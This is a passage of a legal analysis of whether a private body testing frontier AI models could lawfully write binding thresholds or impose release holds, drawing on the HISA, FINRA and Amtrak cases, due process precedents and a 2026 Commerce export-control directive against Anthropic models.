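None of this applies if a court decides that the body is governmental, which it can do even if a statute calls the body private. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, was part of the government for free-speech purposes because Congress had created it by a special law to pursue governmental objectives and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

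A later dispute concerned a 2008 statute that required Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write performance standards together. Freight companies, which own most of the track Amtrak uses, could face penalties if Amtrak's trains ran late. If Amtrak and the agency couldn't agree, an arbitrator could decide the standards.

The freight companies sued, and the D.C. Circuit, another appeals court, struck down the scheme in 2013 as a delegation to a private company. In 2015 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside because the political branches had created Amtrak, controlled its board and supervised its budget. The freight companies won again in 2016, when the D.C. Circuit held that the statute violated due process by letting a self-interested company regulate its competitors, even if that company belonged to the government. In 2018 the court removed the arbitrator and let the rest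 of the scheme stand, so Amtrak could no longer impose a standard without the agency's consent.

According to Duncan, HISA's Authority counts as private under the *Lebron* test. Its founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the Act, and the government appoints none of its directors. They founded it with the Act in mind, since its bylaws, as Hendrix noted, referred to the "contemplated" statute. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would probably also remain private if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded it and Congress recognised it afterwards. If Congress created its own body and let the President appoint most of the board, it would probably be governmental. Congress would then only have to give it an intelligible principle to follow in writing rules, but its leaders would have to be appointed as the Constitution requires for federal officers.

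### Volokh's case against the doctrine

In his 2023 article *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, Emory University law professor Alexander Volokh argues that the Constitution contains no special rule against delegating power to private parties. He thinks courts have treated three separate questions as one, and that the answers don't depend on whether the recipient is private.

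- Did Congress give away too much of its power? An intelligible principle solves this problem for a private body just as it does for an agency.
- Can the recipient hold the power? Anyone who exercises significant federal authority in a continuing position is an officer of the United States, so the President or another authorised official has to appoint them.
- Will the recipient use the power unfairly? A decision-maker with a financial stake in the result violates due process, whether that person is a coal producer or a judge paid out of the fines he imposes.

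He also worries that a general ban would threaten arrangements hardly anyone objects to, such as building laws that incorporate industry electrical codes.

Volokh reads the older cases well. His earlier blog post, *The Horseracing Case and How It Misunderstands Private Delegation* (The Volokh Conspiracy), points out that *Schechter* involved no private delegation, because the industry's codes had no effect until the President approved them. *Carter Coal* fits his third question, since the Court objected to companies regulating their rivals. The D.C. Circuit's 2016 ruling also supports him, because it found the same unfairness in a body that the Supreme Court had already classed as governmental.

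*Consumers' Research*, decided two years after Volokh's article, is much harder to fit into his account. After finding that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance, the Court separately examined whether the nonprofit was subordinate to the agency. If Volokh were right, that second inquiry would have been unnecessary, at least in that form. He could reply that the nonprofit won, and that the Court has still never struck down a law purely because a private body lacked supervision. That fairly describes the holdings, but lower courts clearly treat supervision as a requirement, and anyone drafting an AI statute should assume that they will continue to.

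The disagreement affects how Congress would repair a defective scheme. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, Congress would strengthen the supervising agency, whereas Volokh would have the President nominate the body's members and the Senate confirm them. Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* describes a brief Volokh helped draft, which urged the Supreme Court to apply his theory to HISA. The Fifth Circuit had rejected that theory because the Authority's directors work for a private body. The brief offers a good response, that the government shouldn't be able to avoid the rules on appointing officers by giving officers' powers to a corporation.

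### Adopting a private standard

Congress and federal agencies often make private standards binding by citing them, without copying out the text. In 1893 Congress gave the American Railway Association 90 days to choose a standard height for drawbars, which connect rail cars. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1908, and in *Schechter* it later treated the association's role as acceptable help on a technical matter.

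The safest method is to adopt a fixed edition. If a regulation requires developers to use version 3 of a cyber test, officials can read version 3 and decide whether they want it. The private body can then publish version 4 without changing anyone's legal duties. Federal regulations on incorporation by reference generally limit approval to one edition of a document, and later revisions don't apply until the agency adopts them.

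A statute could instead require developers to pass the body's test "as amended from time to time". The body would then change the law whenever it changed the test, without any decision by the government. Volokh accepts that this kind of open-ended adoption can raise an ordinary nondelegation problem, though he thinks due process depends on whether the people writing the standard gain from it. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, the nondelegation objection would be strong even if the body were completely independent.

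The Supreme Court has declined to hear a case that raised a similar question. Federal Medicaid rules relied on standards from two private actuarial bodies to decide whether a state's contracts with managed care organisations were "actuarially sound". Texas challenged this and lost in the Fifth Circuit. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, cited procedural complications in "reluctantly" agreeing not to hear Texas's appeal, but wrote that the Court needed to clarify the doctrine in a future case.

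### Thresholds that change every quarter

A fixed edition of a standard works better for drawbars than for frontier models. If the tests are updated quarterly, as Hassabis proposes, a regulation that names last year's test could be several versions behind and miss the abilities that worry people this year. Several arrangements could keep a threshold current, but the faster ones carry more legal risk.

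| How a new threshold takes effect | Constitutional risk | Practical drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The agency adopts a fixed edition | Low | The test may be out of date within months |
| The body proposes each update and the agency can approve, reject or rewrite it | Low | Each update may be about two months old when it takes effect |
| The agency sets the danger level and the body replaces the test questions | Fairly low | Harder or easier questions can shift the level unnoticed |
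| Updates apply at once unless the agency suspends them | Uncertain | A developer may lose weeks before anyone corrects a mistake |
| The statute adopts whatever the body publishes | High | Officials can't correct a bad test |

The second row is essentially HISA's procedure. Its 60-day review would barely fit within a quarter. Conventional federal rulemaking often takes more than a year, so Congress would probably need to write a faster procedure into the statute, as it did for horse racing.

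The fourth row has a precedent in securities law, which lets some routine FINRA rule changes take effect on filing and gives the SEC 60 days to suspend them. Using this procedure for a threshold that decides whether a model can go on sale would be risky, because both *Consumers' Research* and the Fifth Circuit's latest opinion stress that the private proposal had no force until the agency approved it.

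The third row looks the most promising. The agency could define the danger in a regulation, for example as the ability to break into a specified type of network without human help in a given share of attempts. The body would then write new test questions each quarter, which is closer to the nonprofit's estimates in *Consumers' Research* than to making policy. But the body could still tighten the rule without admitting it, by replacing a well-defended practice network with a weak one. More models would then break in, and more developers would have to wait. The agency could check for this by running each new test on a few models already on the market and seeing whether their results changed.

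### Can an agency approve a secret test?

The private nondelegation doctrine is about the agency's control over the private body, so hiding tests from developers, as Hassabis proposes, doesn't in itself violate it. But if the body also hid the tests from the agency, officials would be approving something they hadn't seen, and it would be hard to call the body subordinate to the agency.

Federal law also requires agencies to publish their general rules, and a standard they adopt by reference must be reasonably available to the people it affects. A secret test therefore can't be the rule itself. But the agency could publish the capability it wants to measure, the scoring method and the threshold, and keep the individual tasks confidential, much as learner drivers know the syllabus and pass mark for a theory test but not the questions. Congress could relax the publication requirement for AI,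 but due process would still entitle a developer to fair notice of what it has to do.

How much the agency's approval means depends on its staff. CAISI is the obvious candidate to review the tests, but it may lack the resources. Even if the agency lacked the expertise to question the body, the arrangement would probably survive a constitutional challenge after *Consumers' Research*. The agency would still have to defend its approval under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. A developer that failed the test could challenge the threshold in court, and the body's recommendation alone would be a weak justification for it.

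## Can a private body itself block a release or punish a developer?

A private body can test a model and recommend that a federal agency stop its release. It is doubtful whether Congress can let the body stop the release itself before the agency agrees. Two federal appeals courts have disagreed on a similar question about horse racing, and a third stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC reviewed the case.

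Suppose Congress has dealt with the rule-writing problem by having a federal agency approve the cyber test and its threshold and giving it the power to rewrite both. The statute lets the testing body decide whether a particular model has failed, and it imposes a fine on any developer that ignores a hold order. The non-member in the hypothetical case could ignore the committee when only contract law applied, but now it has to obey a hold order.

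### Why enforcement is harder to delegate than rule-writing

The agency reviews a private body's rule once, before it binds anyone. Enforcement is a long series of decisions about particular companies, and many of those decisions cause harm before an official could review them. An agency-approved rule would only loosely control an AI body's choices about which developer to investigate first, how many internal records to demand, whether a borderline score counts as a failure and whether to offer a settlement.

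HISA's private regulator, the Authority, had listed 3,307 enforcement rulings on its website by June 2026, according to the Fifth Circuit's latest opinion. In one case, a vet had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer under rules the FTC had approved, but no federal official had to approve the search itself. The vet received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban from practice. He appealed to an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside an agency, and lost. The FTC then declined to review the decision.

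Duncan also draws a constitutional distinction between writing rules, which is close to legislating, and investigating, suing and punishing, which are executive functions. He applies the private nondelegation doctrine equally to both.

Private people enforce some federal laws. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can sue a company that cheated the government and keep part of the money. Duncan thinks these suits differ from the Authority's because the government can take over the whistleblower's case, veto a settlement or have the suit dismissed. The FTC has none of those powers over the Authority's lawsuits.

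### The Fifth Circuit's objection to late review

After deciding *Consumers' Research* in June 2025, the Supreme Court told three appeals courts to reconsider their HISA rulings. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit reissued its 2024 decision and declared HISA's enforcement provisions unconstitutional.

Under HISA, the Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises, impose penalties and ask a court for an injunction, all without the FTC's permission. A private contractor does much of this work in doping cases. Someone who receives a penalty can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the FTC, and either can decide the case afresh. But the penalty applies as soon as the Authority announces it, unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

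The Authority's best argument was that it wasn't in charge, because the FTC could reverse every penalty. Duncan answered that by the time of an appeal, the Authority has already investigated, searched, charged and fined someone. He imagined a city that let private car enthusiasts pull over and ticket speeding drivers. The enthusiasts would be enforcing the law, he reasoned, even if the mayor could cancel the tickets.

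Many cases also settle before the FTC rules on them. The Authority fined one woman $55,000 and banned her from racing for four years. She appealed and then settled, so the FTC never decided whether the penalty was right. When the Authority sues for an injunction, HISA gives the FTC no role, even afterwards.

The Authority also argued that the FTC could use its power to change the rules and require its own approval in advance. Duncan rejected this because Congress had divided the enforcement work in the statute, and an agency can't rewrite a statute. He pointed out that Congress knew how to put the FTC in charge, since in cases about deceptive horse sales the Authority can only recommend that the FTC take action.

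### The Sixth Circuit's answer

The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same provisions on 17 December 2025 against a facial challenge, which claims that a law is invalid in every application. Such a challenge fails if the government shows that some applications are valid.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the court found that the law could validly be applied to the Authority's internal disciplinary cases, because the FTC and its judges can review the penalties. The court added that the FTC could tighten its control by rule, for example by limiting investigations, giving suspects more rights or requiring the Authority to ask permission before it enforces anything.

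The FTC did some of this two days later, when it approved a rule requiring the Authority to get the FTC's consent before issuing a subpoena or filing a civil enforcement suit. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), the Justice Department's Supreme Court filing, describes the rule. Under Duncan's reasoning, the FTC had no power to make it. His position seems hard to reconcile with the rest of HISA, which requires the FTC to approve the Authority's rules on investigations and subpoenas and lets the FTC change them later.

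Sauer and colleagues use the limit on how often a jockey may strike a horse to show that some enforcement must be valid. The Authority watches a video of the race and decides that the jockey broke the limit. An FTC judge can then watch the same video and make a new decision, so in practice the Authority has only made a recommendation. This works well if the penalty waits for the judge, but badly if the jockey has already served a suspension by the time the judge sees the video.

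The Sixth Circuit left other enforcement questions for a case about an actual enforcement action. A developer under a hold order would bring that kind of case, and it could challenge the order without proving that the whole statute was invalid. The court has therefore not endorsed a private order that bars a company from the market while it waits for an agency.

### What happens to HISA now

The Eighth Circuit, which has the third case, sided with the Authority in 2024 but had not ruled again by June 2026, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*. HISA generally remained in effect despite the Fifth Circuit's ruling, but an injunction still blocked enforcement in Louisiana.

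In August the Authority and the federal government each asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. The government wants the Court to take those two cases and hold Oklahoma's petition against the Sixth Circuit's ruling until it decides them. All three petitions were pending on 8 September 2026. The Court often takes a case when appeals courts disagree about whether a federal statute is constitutional, so review seems likely.

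The result is hard to predict. The Court suspended the Fifth Circuit's earlier enforcement ruling in October 2024, as Jenner & Block reported, but a temporary order doesn't settle who is right. *The Fifth Circuit's Holding in National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2025), a law review comment on that ruling, warns that the ruling could have disastrous consequences outside racing as well. Anyone drafting an AI statute before the Court rules should assume that the stricter view might win.

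### FINRA's attempt to expel Alpine

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit considered a penalty that would have closed a business. A FINRA panel had found that Alpine, a Utah brokerage, misused its customers' money, partly by charging account fees of $5,000 a month. The panel ordered Alpine expelled and told it to stop the misconduct in the meantime. While Alpine's appeal within FINRA was pending, FINRA accused it of disobeying the order to stop and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it immediately.

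The law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA. Expulsion would probably have put Alpine out of business before the SEC looked at the merits. Alpine asked for a preliminary injunction and appealed when the trial judge refused.

The D.C. Circuit granted Alpine part of the relief it wanted. It held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that the private nondelegation doctrine forbids an expulsion before SEC review, even though the SEC can suspend an expulsion while it considers an appeal. FINRA could continue the fast-track hearing, but it could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion or Alpine had let the time for seeking review run out.

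The court ruled only on which claims were likely to succeed, so it didn't finally resolve the question of expulsion. It also didn't decide whether FINRA can impose fines or short suspensions that take effect before SEC review, or whether FINRA's hearing officers must be appointed by the government. One judge would have stopped the whole proceeding.

A Cato Institute commentary on proposals for an AI version of FINRA connects the ruling to the importance of membership. A firm expelled from FINRA could not carry on without its membership, unlike someone expelled from a private club. If Congress made certification a condition of releasing a frontier model, an AI body that could withdraw certificates would have similar power. A 60-day hold is less final than expulsion, but a start-up with one product and little cash might not survive it, whereas Google would.

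FINRA is still a better model for Congress than HISA's Authority. Duncan points out that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove its directors for cause and take away its regulatory role. Only the SEC can bring the civil suits. The FTC has none of these powers over the Authority. An AI statute modeled on FINRA's would therefore have a better chance in the Fifth Circuit, but it could still fail, because Duncan expressly gave no opinion on whether FINRA's arrangement is constitutional.

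### The Appointments Clause objection

Some critics think no amount of supervision can make a private enforcer constitutional. Like Volokh, they rely on the Appointments Clause, which governs who may appoint federal officers.

In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the free-market Washington Legal Foundation, argues that FINRA's staff examine brokers, enforce securities law and write regulations although nobody appointed them as the Constitution requires. The foundation made the same argument in a summer 2026 brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If the argument is right, an AI body built like FINRA would be unconstitutional from the start.

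Morgan cites no court that has accepted this argument. FINRA's defenders can reply that FINRA is a private corporation whose board the government doesn't choose, so its staff aren't federal officers. The Fifth Circuit accepted similar reasoning for the Authority. Defenders can add that the President appoints the SEC's commissioners, who can overturn FINRA's disciplinary decisions.

The Sixth Circuit relied on decisions going back to 1952 that upheld FINRA's predecessor because the SEC controlled it. Duncan reads those decisions more narrowly and says none of them considered whether Congress may delegate executive power to a private body.

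Morgan has some support from the government's lawyers. In 2007 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the clause covers anyone with significant and continuing federal authority, including people who work for private employers. Duncan thought only the Supreme Court could adopt that test. According to SCOTUSblog's *Gulf Coast Racing, LLC v. Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, Inc*, Gulf Coast Racing, a company that had challenged HISA, asked the Court to consider the question. In June 2025 the Court sent the case back without answering it.

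Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, a developer can't win on both the appointments objection and the private nondelegation objection, because the body must be either governmental or private. The developer can challenge how the directors got their jobs only if the body is governmental, and can object to weak supervision under the private nondelegation doctrine only if it is private. The horse-racing groups that sued over supervision called Gulf Coast's appointments claim "fundamentally incompatible" with their own.

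Congress could avoid most of this trouble by leaving the final order to a properly appointed official. If the body only tests and recommends, the argument that its directors exercise federal power is much weaker.

### When a private body counts as governmental

The *Lebron* test, under which Amtrak counts as part of the government, depends mainly on who created a corporation and who appoints its directors. The Congressional Research Service notes that since the Supreme Court's second Amtrak ruling, some courts also consider who sets the body's mission, budget and daily work.

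The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which polices auditors, is a close model for a governmental AI body. By statute it is a private nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), a Supreme Court case challenging the board, both sides agreed that it was part of the government.

If a court classed an AI body as governmental, Congress could let it issue hold orders as well as write rules, provided that Congress gave it an intelligible principle to follow and its leaders were validly appointed. The constitutional limits on searches and speech restrictions would also apply directly to the body.

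The President would probably also gain much more control over the body. In *Free Enterprise Fund* the Court struck down rules that made the accounting board's members especially hard to dismiss. According to the law firm MoloLamken, in 2026 the Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect agencies such as the FTC from presidential control, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. A President might therefore be able to dismiss directors who had held back a favoured company's model, which would defeat much of the purpose of Hassabis's independent majority.

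### What due process gives the developer

The Due Process Clause doesn't bind a truly private body, but an agency that approves or enforces the body's hold order has to comply with the clause. Congress can also require the body by statute to use fair procedures, as it did for HISA's Authority.

The developer first needs a protected interest. Courts usually treat an existing licence or right to sell as property. If Congress banned unlicensed frontier releases and let officials refuse a licence for any reason, a developer that had never held one might have no protected interest. It would have a stronger claim if the statute entitled developers to release any model that passed the test.

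**Notice** means that the developer has to know what it did wrong and see enough of the evidence to answer. *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014) arose after the President ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind-farm projects near a US Navy site. The D.C. Circuit held that the government could keep classified material secret but had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. An agency enforcing a hold should therefore expect to hand over the record of what the model did in the cyber test, even if it withholds some of the test questions.

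**A neutral decision-maker.** A vote by rival developers would closely resemble the situation in *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973). Alabama's optometry board, made up entirely of independent optometrists, brought charges against optometrists who worked for a chain of shops. The Supreme Court agreed that the board was too biased to hear the case because its members stood to gain customers if they won. Having the same body test a model and judge the result is less of a problem. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Court let a medical board investigate a doctor and then rule on his case.

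The most useful precedent on prompt hearings is *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), a horse racing case. New York had suspended a trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing, because the test gave it good reason. But the suspension violated due process because state law didn't guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards, and he might have served all 15 days before he got one.

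A delay of weeks can be acceptable. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), regulators suspended a bank's president after a grand jury charged him with a crime. The law allowed up to 90 days between his request for a hearing and a decision. The Court upheld it, partly because the grand jury's charge made a baseless suspension unlikely. A court would have less reason to trust a new cyber test that nobody has checked independently.

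Officials can act first and hold a hearing later when waiting would endanger the public. The Supreme Court let Chicago destroy spoiled poultry on that basis in 1908. A model that can attack power grids without help is at least as good a reason to act quickly. The argument is weaker if customers already have the model, as in the version of the hypothetical case where the committee tested a public preview.

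An emergency doesn't solve the delegation problem, however. Public officials condemned the poultry. Danger may justify letting an agency sign a hold before it hears from the developer, but it isn't a reason to let a private committee impose a hold without the agency's signature.

A developer facing a fine for ignoring the hold may be entitled to have a court decide the case. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people whom the SEC wants to fine for securities fraud have a right to a jury. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Intuit Inc. v. FTC* reports that in March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that the FTC can't decide deceptive-advertising claims in-house. Both cases involved forms of deception, which courts have long handled. Breaking a safety order is a newer kind of offence, and in 1977 the Supreme Court let an agency impose workplace-safety fines without a jury. It would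 still be safest for the agency to sue in court.

### The hold order with review on day 45

In the first version of the statute, the committee votes on day 0 and the hold binds the developer at once. The developer appeals immediately, and the agency decides the appeal on day 45. Until then, the developer can't release the model unless the agency chooses to suspend the hold.

The Fifth Circuit would very probably strike down this hold. A private body would keep a product off the market for 45 days without any official's approval, which is worse than the fines that troubled Judge Duncan. He also relied on a passage in *Consumers' Research* where the Supreme Court stressed that the private nonprofit's figures had no "legal (or, indeed, practical) effect" until the agency acted. A hold that starts on day 0 has legal and practical effect before any agency acts.

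The Sixth Circuit would probably uphold the statute against a facial challenge, since the agency can review holds and could make a rule suspending them during an appeal. If the agency hadn't made such a rule, a developer could challenge the order against it. The developer would have a strong argument that review on day 45 of a 60-day hold doesn't leave the agency in control.

Under *Alpine*, much would depend on how badly the delay hurt the developer. A start-up that would run out of money before day 45 could argue that the hold was as final as an expulsion. A large developer with other models on sale would have more trouble getting a preliminary injunction, because it would lose sales rather than its business.

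All three courts might also hear a due process claim based on *Barchi*. Even a complete victory on day 45 of the 60-day hold would spare the developer only 15 days.

### The hold order that needs a signature

In the second version, the committee's vote is only a recommendation. The body sends it to the agency with the test record on day 0, and the developer has until day 3 to reply. An official with authority to refuse or change the hold signs it on day 5. The 60 days start when the official signs.

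| Whose reasoning | Binding at once, review on day 45 | Binding only on signature |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Very probably invalid | Probably valid |
| Sixth Circuit | Statute probably survives a facial challenge, but the developer can attack its own order | Valid |
| D.C. Circuit in *Alpine* | Doubtful if the hold would close the business, otherwise open | Probably valid |

The Fifth Circuit might still object to part of the second version. If the body could subpoena the developer's records without asking the agency, that power would be vulnerable even though the hold itself was sound. Congress could solve this by having the agency issue the subpoenas.

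Some agencies would be tempted to treat their own silence as approval of a private body's decision, as the FCC's rules did in *Consumers' Research*. A court might be less willing to accept this when the decision bars a particular company from selling a product, since no official would have considered that company's case. The agency could reduce that risk with little effort by having an official sign each decision.

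The practical weakness is that the developer could release the model before day 5. Congress could prevent this by requiring every frontier developer to give notice and wait a fixed period, such as ten days, before a release. Large companies that plan to merge already have to notify the government and usually wait 30 days. The pause would then come from Congress, and the agency would have time to read the test results. In an emergency, the agency could sign within hours.

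### Why a short delay can matter as much as a ban

A developer whose model is ahead of its rivals may have only a few months before they catch up. If a temporary order delays the release by two months, customers may sign long contracts with someone else, and the model may no longer be the best available when it goes on sale. Much of the commercial loss would remain after the order ended.

Courts can do little about an order after it expires. Judges usually dismiss the case at that point, although there is an exception for short orders that the same company is likely to face again. Winning under that exception would help the company with its next model. Damages are also hard to recover, because courts give FINRA and the stock exchanges immunity when they act as regulators. An AI body with similar duties would presumably claim the same immunity.

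The developer may therefore give in long before day 45. It could agree to remove a feature or accept extra monitoring to release earlier, even if it thought the test was wrong. Duncan's point about settlements applies especially here, because the agency would never see the dispute. In June 2026 Anthropic negotiated with public officials and got out of the government's export controls in two weeks. A private committee that could start the 60 days by its own vote would have similar bargaining power over every developer it tested.

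## Can the President or an agency confer the power without a new statute?

Without a new statute, the President or an agency probably cannot give a private body the power to decide which AI models developers may release. An agency can delegate only the powers Congress has given it, and courts presume that it may not delegate even those to an outsider. No current statute clearly gives an agency authority over AI releases. Export control law comes closest, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used it against two models without involving any private body.

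### Delegating a decision and taking advice

The leading case on subdelegation, in which an agency hands its power to someone else, is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). Congress had told the FCC to decide which parts of their networks established telephone companies must share with new competitors, based partly on whether the competitors would be "impaired" without access. Because conditions varied between local markets, the FCC left much of that decision to state regulators. A company that disliked a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but the FCC didn't promise to give one by any particular date, or at all.

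The court struck down the arrangement. Courts presume that an agency may delegate to its own staff, but that it may not delegate to outsiders without affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. The court worried that the public would lose track of who was responsible, and that outsiders might pursue their own goals. The FCC pointed out that the statute didn't forbid it to share the decision, but the court replied that Congress's silence doesn't give an agency power.

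In *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, Stephenson (2023) recalls that as a law clerk he found the law in this area "a confusing mess", and he credits the opinion with putting it in order. The opinion did so partly by listing the outside help that agencies may accept.

- An agency with broad discretion to grant permits can make another body's approval a condition, if the two decisions are reasonably connected. The managers of a national seashore could require drivers to get the neighbouring town's permit first.
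- It can use outsiders to gather facts. One agency hired a contractor to inspect treatment centres but decided for itself which to certify.
- It can take advice on policy, provided that it doesn't merely "rubber-stamp" what it receives.

Here too, then, the testing body could recommend the hold order, but an official would have to make the decision.

The D.C. Circuit's ban on rubber-stamping looks stricter than *Consumers' Research*, in which the Supreme Court did not object to how readily the FCC approved a nonprofit's figures. But the Supreme Court was deciding what the Constitution allows, while the D.C. Circuit was deciding whether Congress had let the FCC share a particular decision. An agency whose statute never mentions a private body would be wise to follow the D.C. Circuit's rule.

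### The SEC's statute

The Bessent plan would have the new AI regulator report to the SEC. Under the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC oversees self-regulatory organizations such as stock exchanges, associations of brokers and dealers, and clearing agencies. A body that tests language models is none of these. The Act also bars a brokers' association from using its statutory authority to regulate matters unrelated to the Act's purposes. So FINRA can restrict how brokers use AI, but it couldn't regulate model releases even if the SEC asked it to.

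The SEC would gain some influence if the largest developers sold shares to the public. Eastland and Cook reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering this within the next year. A listed company that concealed a failed cyber test might mislead its investors, and the SEC could punish it for that. However, these rules govern only what a company tells investors, so a developer could disclose the failure and release the model the same day.

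### The standards institute and CAISI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, knows far more about testing AI but can't order a delay either. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to develop a *voluntary* framework for managing AI risks. The Commerce Secretary can make some of NIST's security standards compulsory for the federal government's own computer systems, but this power doesn't cover what private companies sell.

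CAISI is part of NIST. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June 2026 that CAISI still lacked formal authorisation from Congress, and that a draft House bill would provide it while keeping the centre's standards voluntary. A department can usually set up an office without a special statute, so CAISI isn't unlawful, but it has no more power than its department.

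A 1995 statute encourages federal agencies to use private consensus standards, but only in carrying out work that Congress has already given them. Even if CAISI adopted the private body's cyber test, a developer whose model failed it would have no legal duty to delay the release.

### The export-control letter of June 2026

Commerce has much stronger powers over exports. On 12 June 2026 Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality.

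Commerce has often used such letters to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this one's breadth unprecedented, because the letters normally concern specific customers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second letter on 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

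No private body made any of these decisions, so the rules on delegation didn't matter. The legal dispute was about whether Commerce itself had the power.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce's regulations let it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second provision is a poor fit for a rule that covered every foreign national in the world.

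A more basic problem is that using a model may not be an export. A user abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress has been considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing statute doesn't cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply as a release of the model's technology.

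Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories use a model's replies for distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the regulations don't restrict showing foreigners compiled software within the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Commerce's argument still has some force, because Anthropic says foreign laboratories have distilled its models. But the argument would justify limits on bulk querying better than it would justify a ban on every foreign user.

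Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to Commerce. Three days after Lutnick's letter, he called the department's legal authority "plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He has also suggested that an individual answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. That could cover some dangerous answers, but the letter restricted the models themselves.

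The June episode seems unlikely to produce a ruling on these arguments. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the company's claim that Commerce had exceeded the export statute. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, so the case is probably moot. Congress exempted these export decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so future challengers would have to show that Commerce plainly exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution.

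### Could Commerce rely on the private body's test?

If Commerce does have this power over models, it could let a private body contribute to its decisions. In the hypothetical case, the committee could send Commerce the model's failing result, and an official who found it convincing could issue an export-control letter lasting 60 days. The non-member would then be under a government order. It could still release the model to Americans if it could keep foreign nationals out, which Anthropic could not do.

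Commerce might also want to license only models that the body has passed. The national seashore's permit rule offers some support, but the second permit there came from a town government. A closer precedent is *Tabor v. Joint Board for Enrollment of Actuaries* (1977), which the D.C. Circuit discussed in *US Telecom*. A federal board certified actuaries to work on pension plans, and applicants could take either its exam or one set by a recognised private society. The court accepted this because the board supervised the process and the private exam was only a short cut.

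Commerce could similarly let a developer qualify for a licence by passing either CAISI's test or the private body's. If the private test were the only way to qualify, Commerce would hand over nearly the whole decision, as the FCC did.

### The end of deference and the major questions doctrine

Under the *Chevron* rule, courts accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute, which helped agencies defend broad readings. The Supreme Court abolished the rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

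Courts may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if it is consistent and long-standing. That would hurt Commerce, which long held that remote access isn't an export. *Loper Bright* matters less for subdelegation, because the D.C. Circuit had already refused to apply *Chevron* there.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act to set power-station emission limits that the industry could meet only by moving from coal to gas and renewables. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly authorised the agency to decide how the whole country should generate its electricity.

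A rule barring the sale of any frontier model without a private body's approval would be an obvious target for this doctrine, because it would control a very large industry and no statute on exports, securities or technical standards clearly allows it. The agency would have to show clear authority both to restrict releases and to share that power with a private body.

A single 60-day export control on one dangerous model is easier to defend, because it affects one product for a limited time and Congress gave Commerce broad power over exports. The government would also argue that the major questions doctrine doesn't apply to national security. Justice Kavanaugh made a similar argument about foreign affairs in his dissent in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026). The Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't authorise tariffs, but only three of the six justices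 in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

That emergency law would be a weak basis for holding back a model anyway. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the law exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers.

### What an executive order can do

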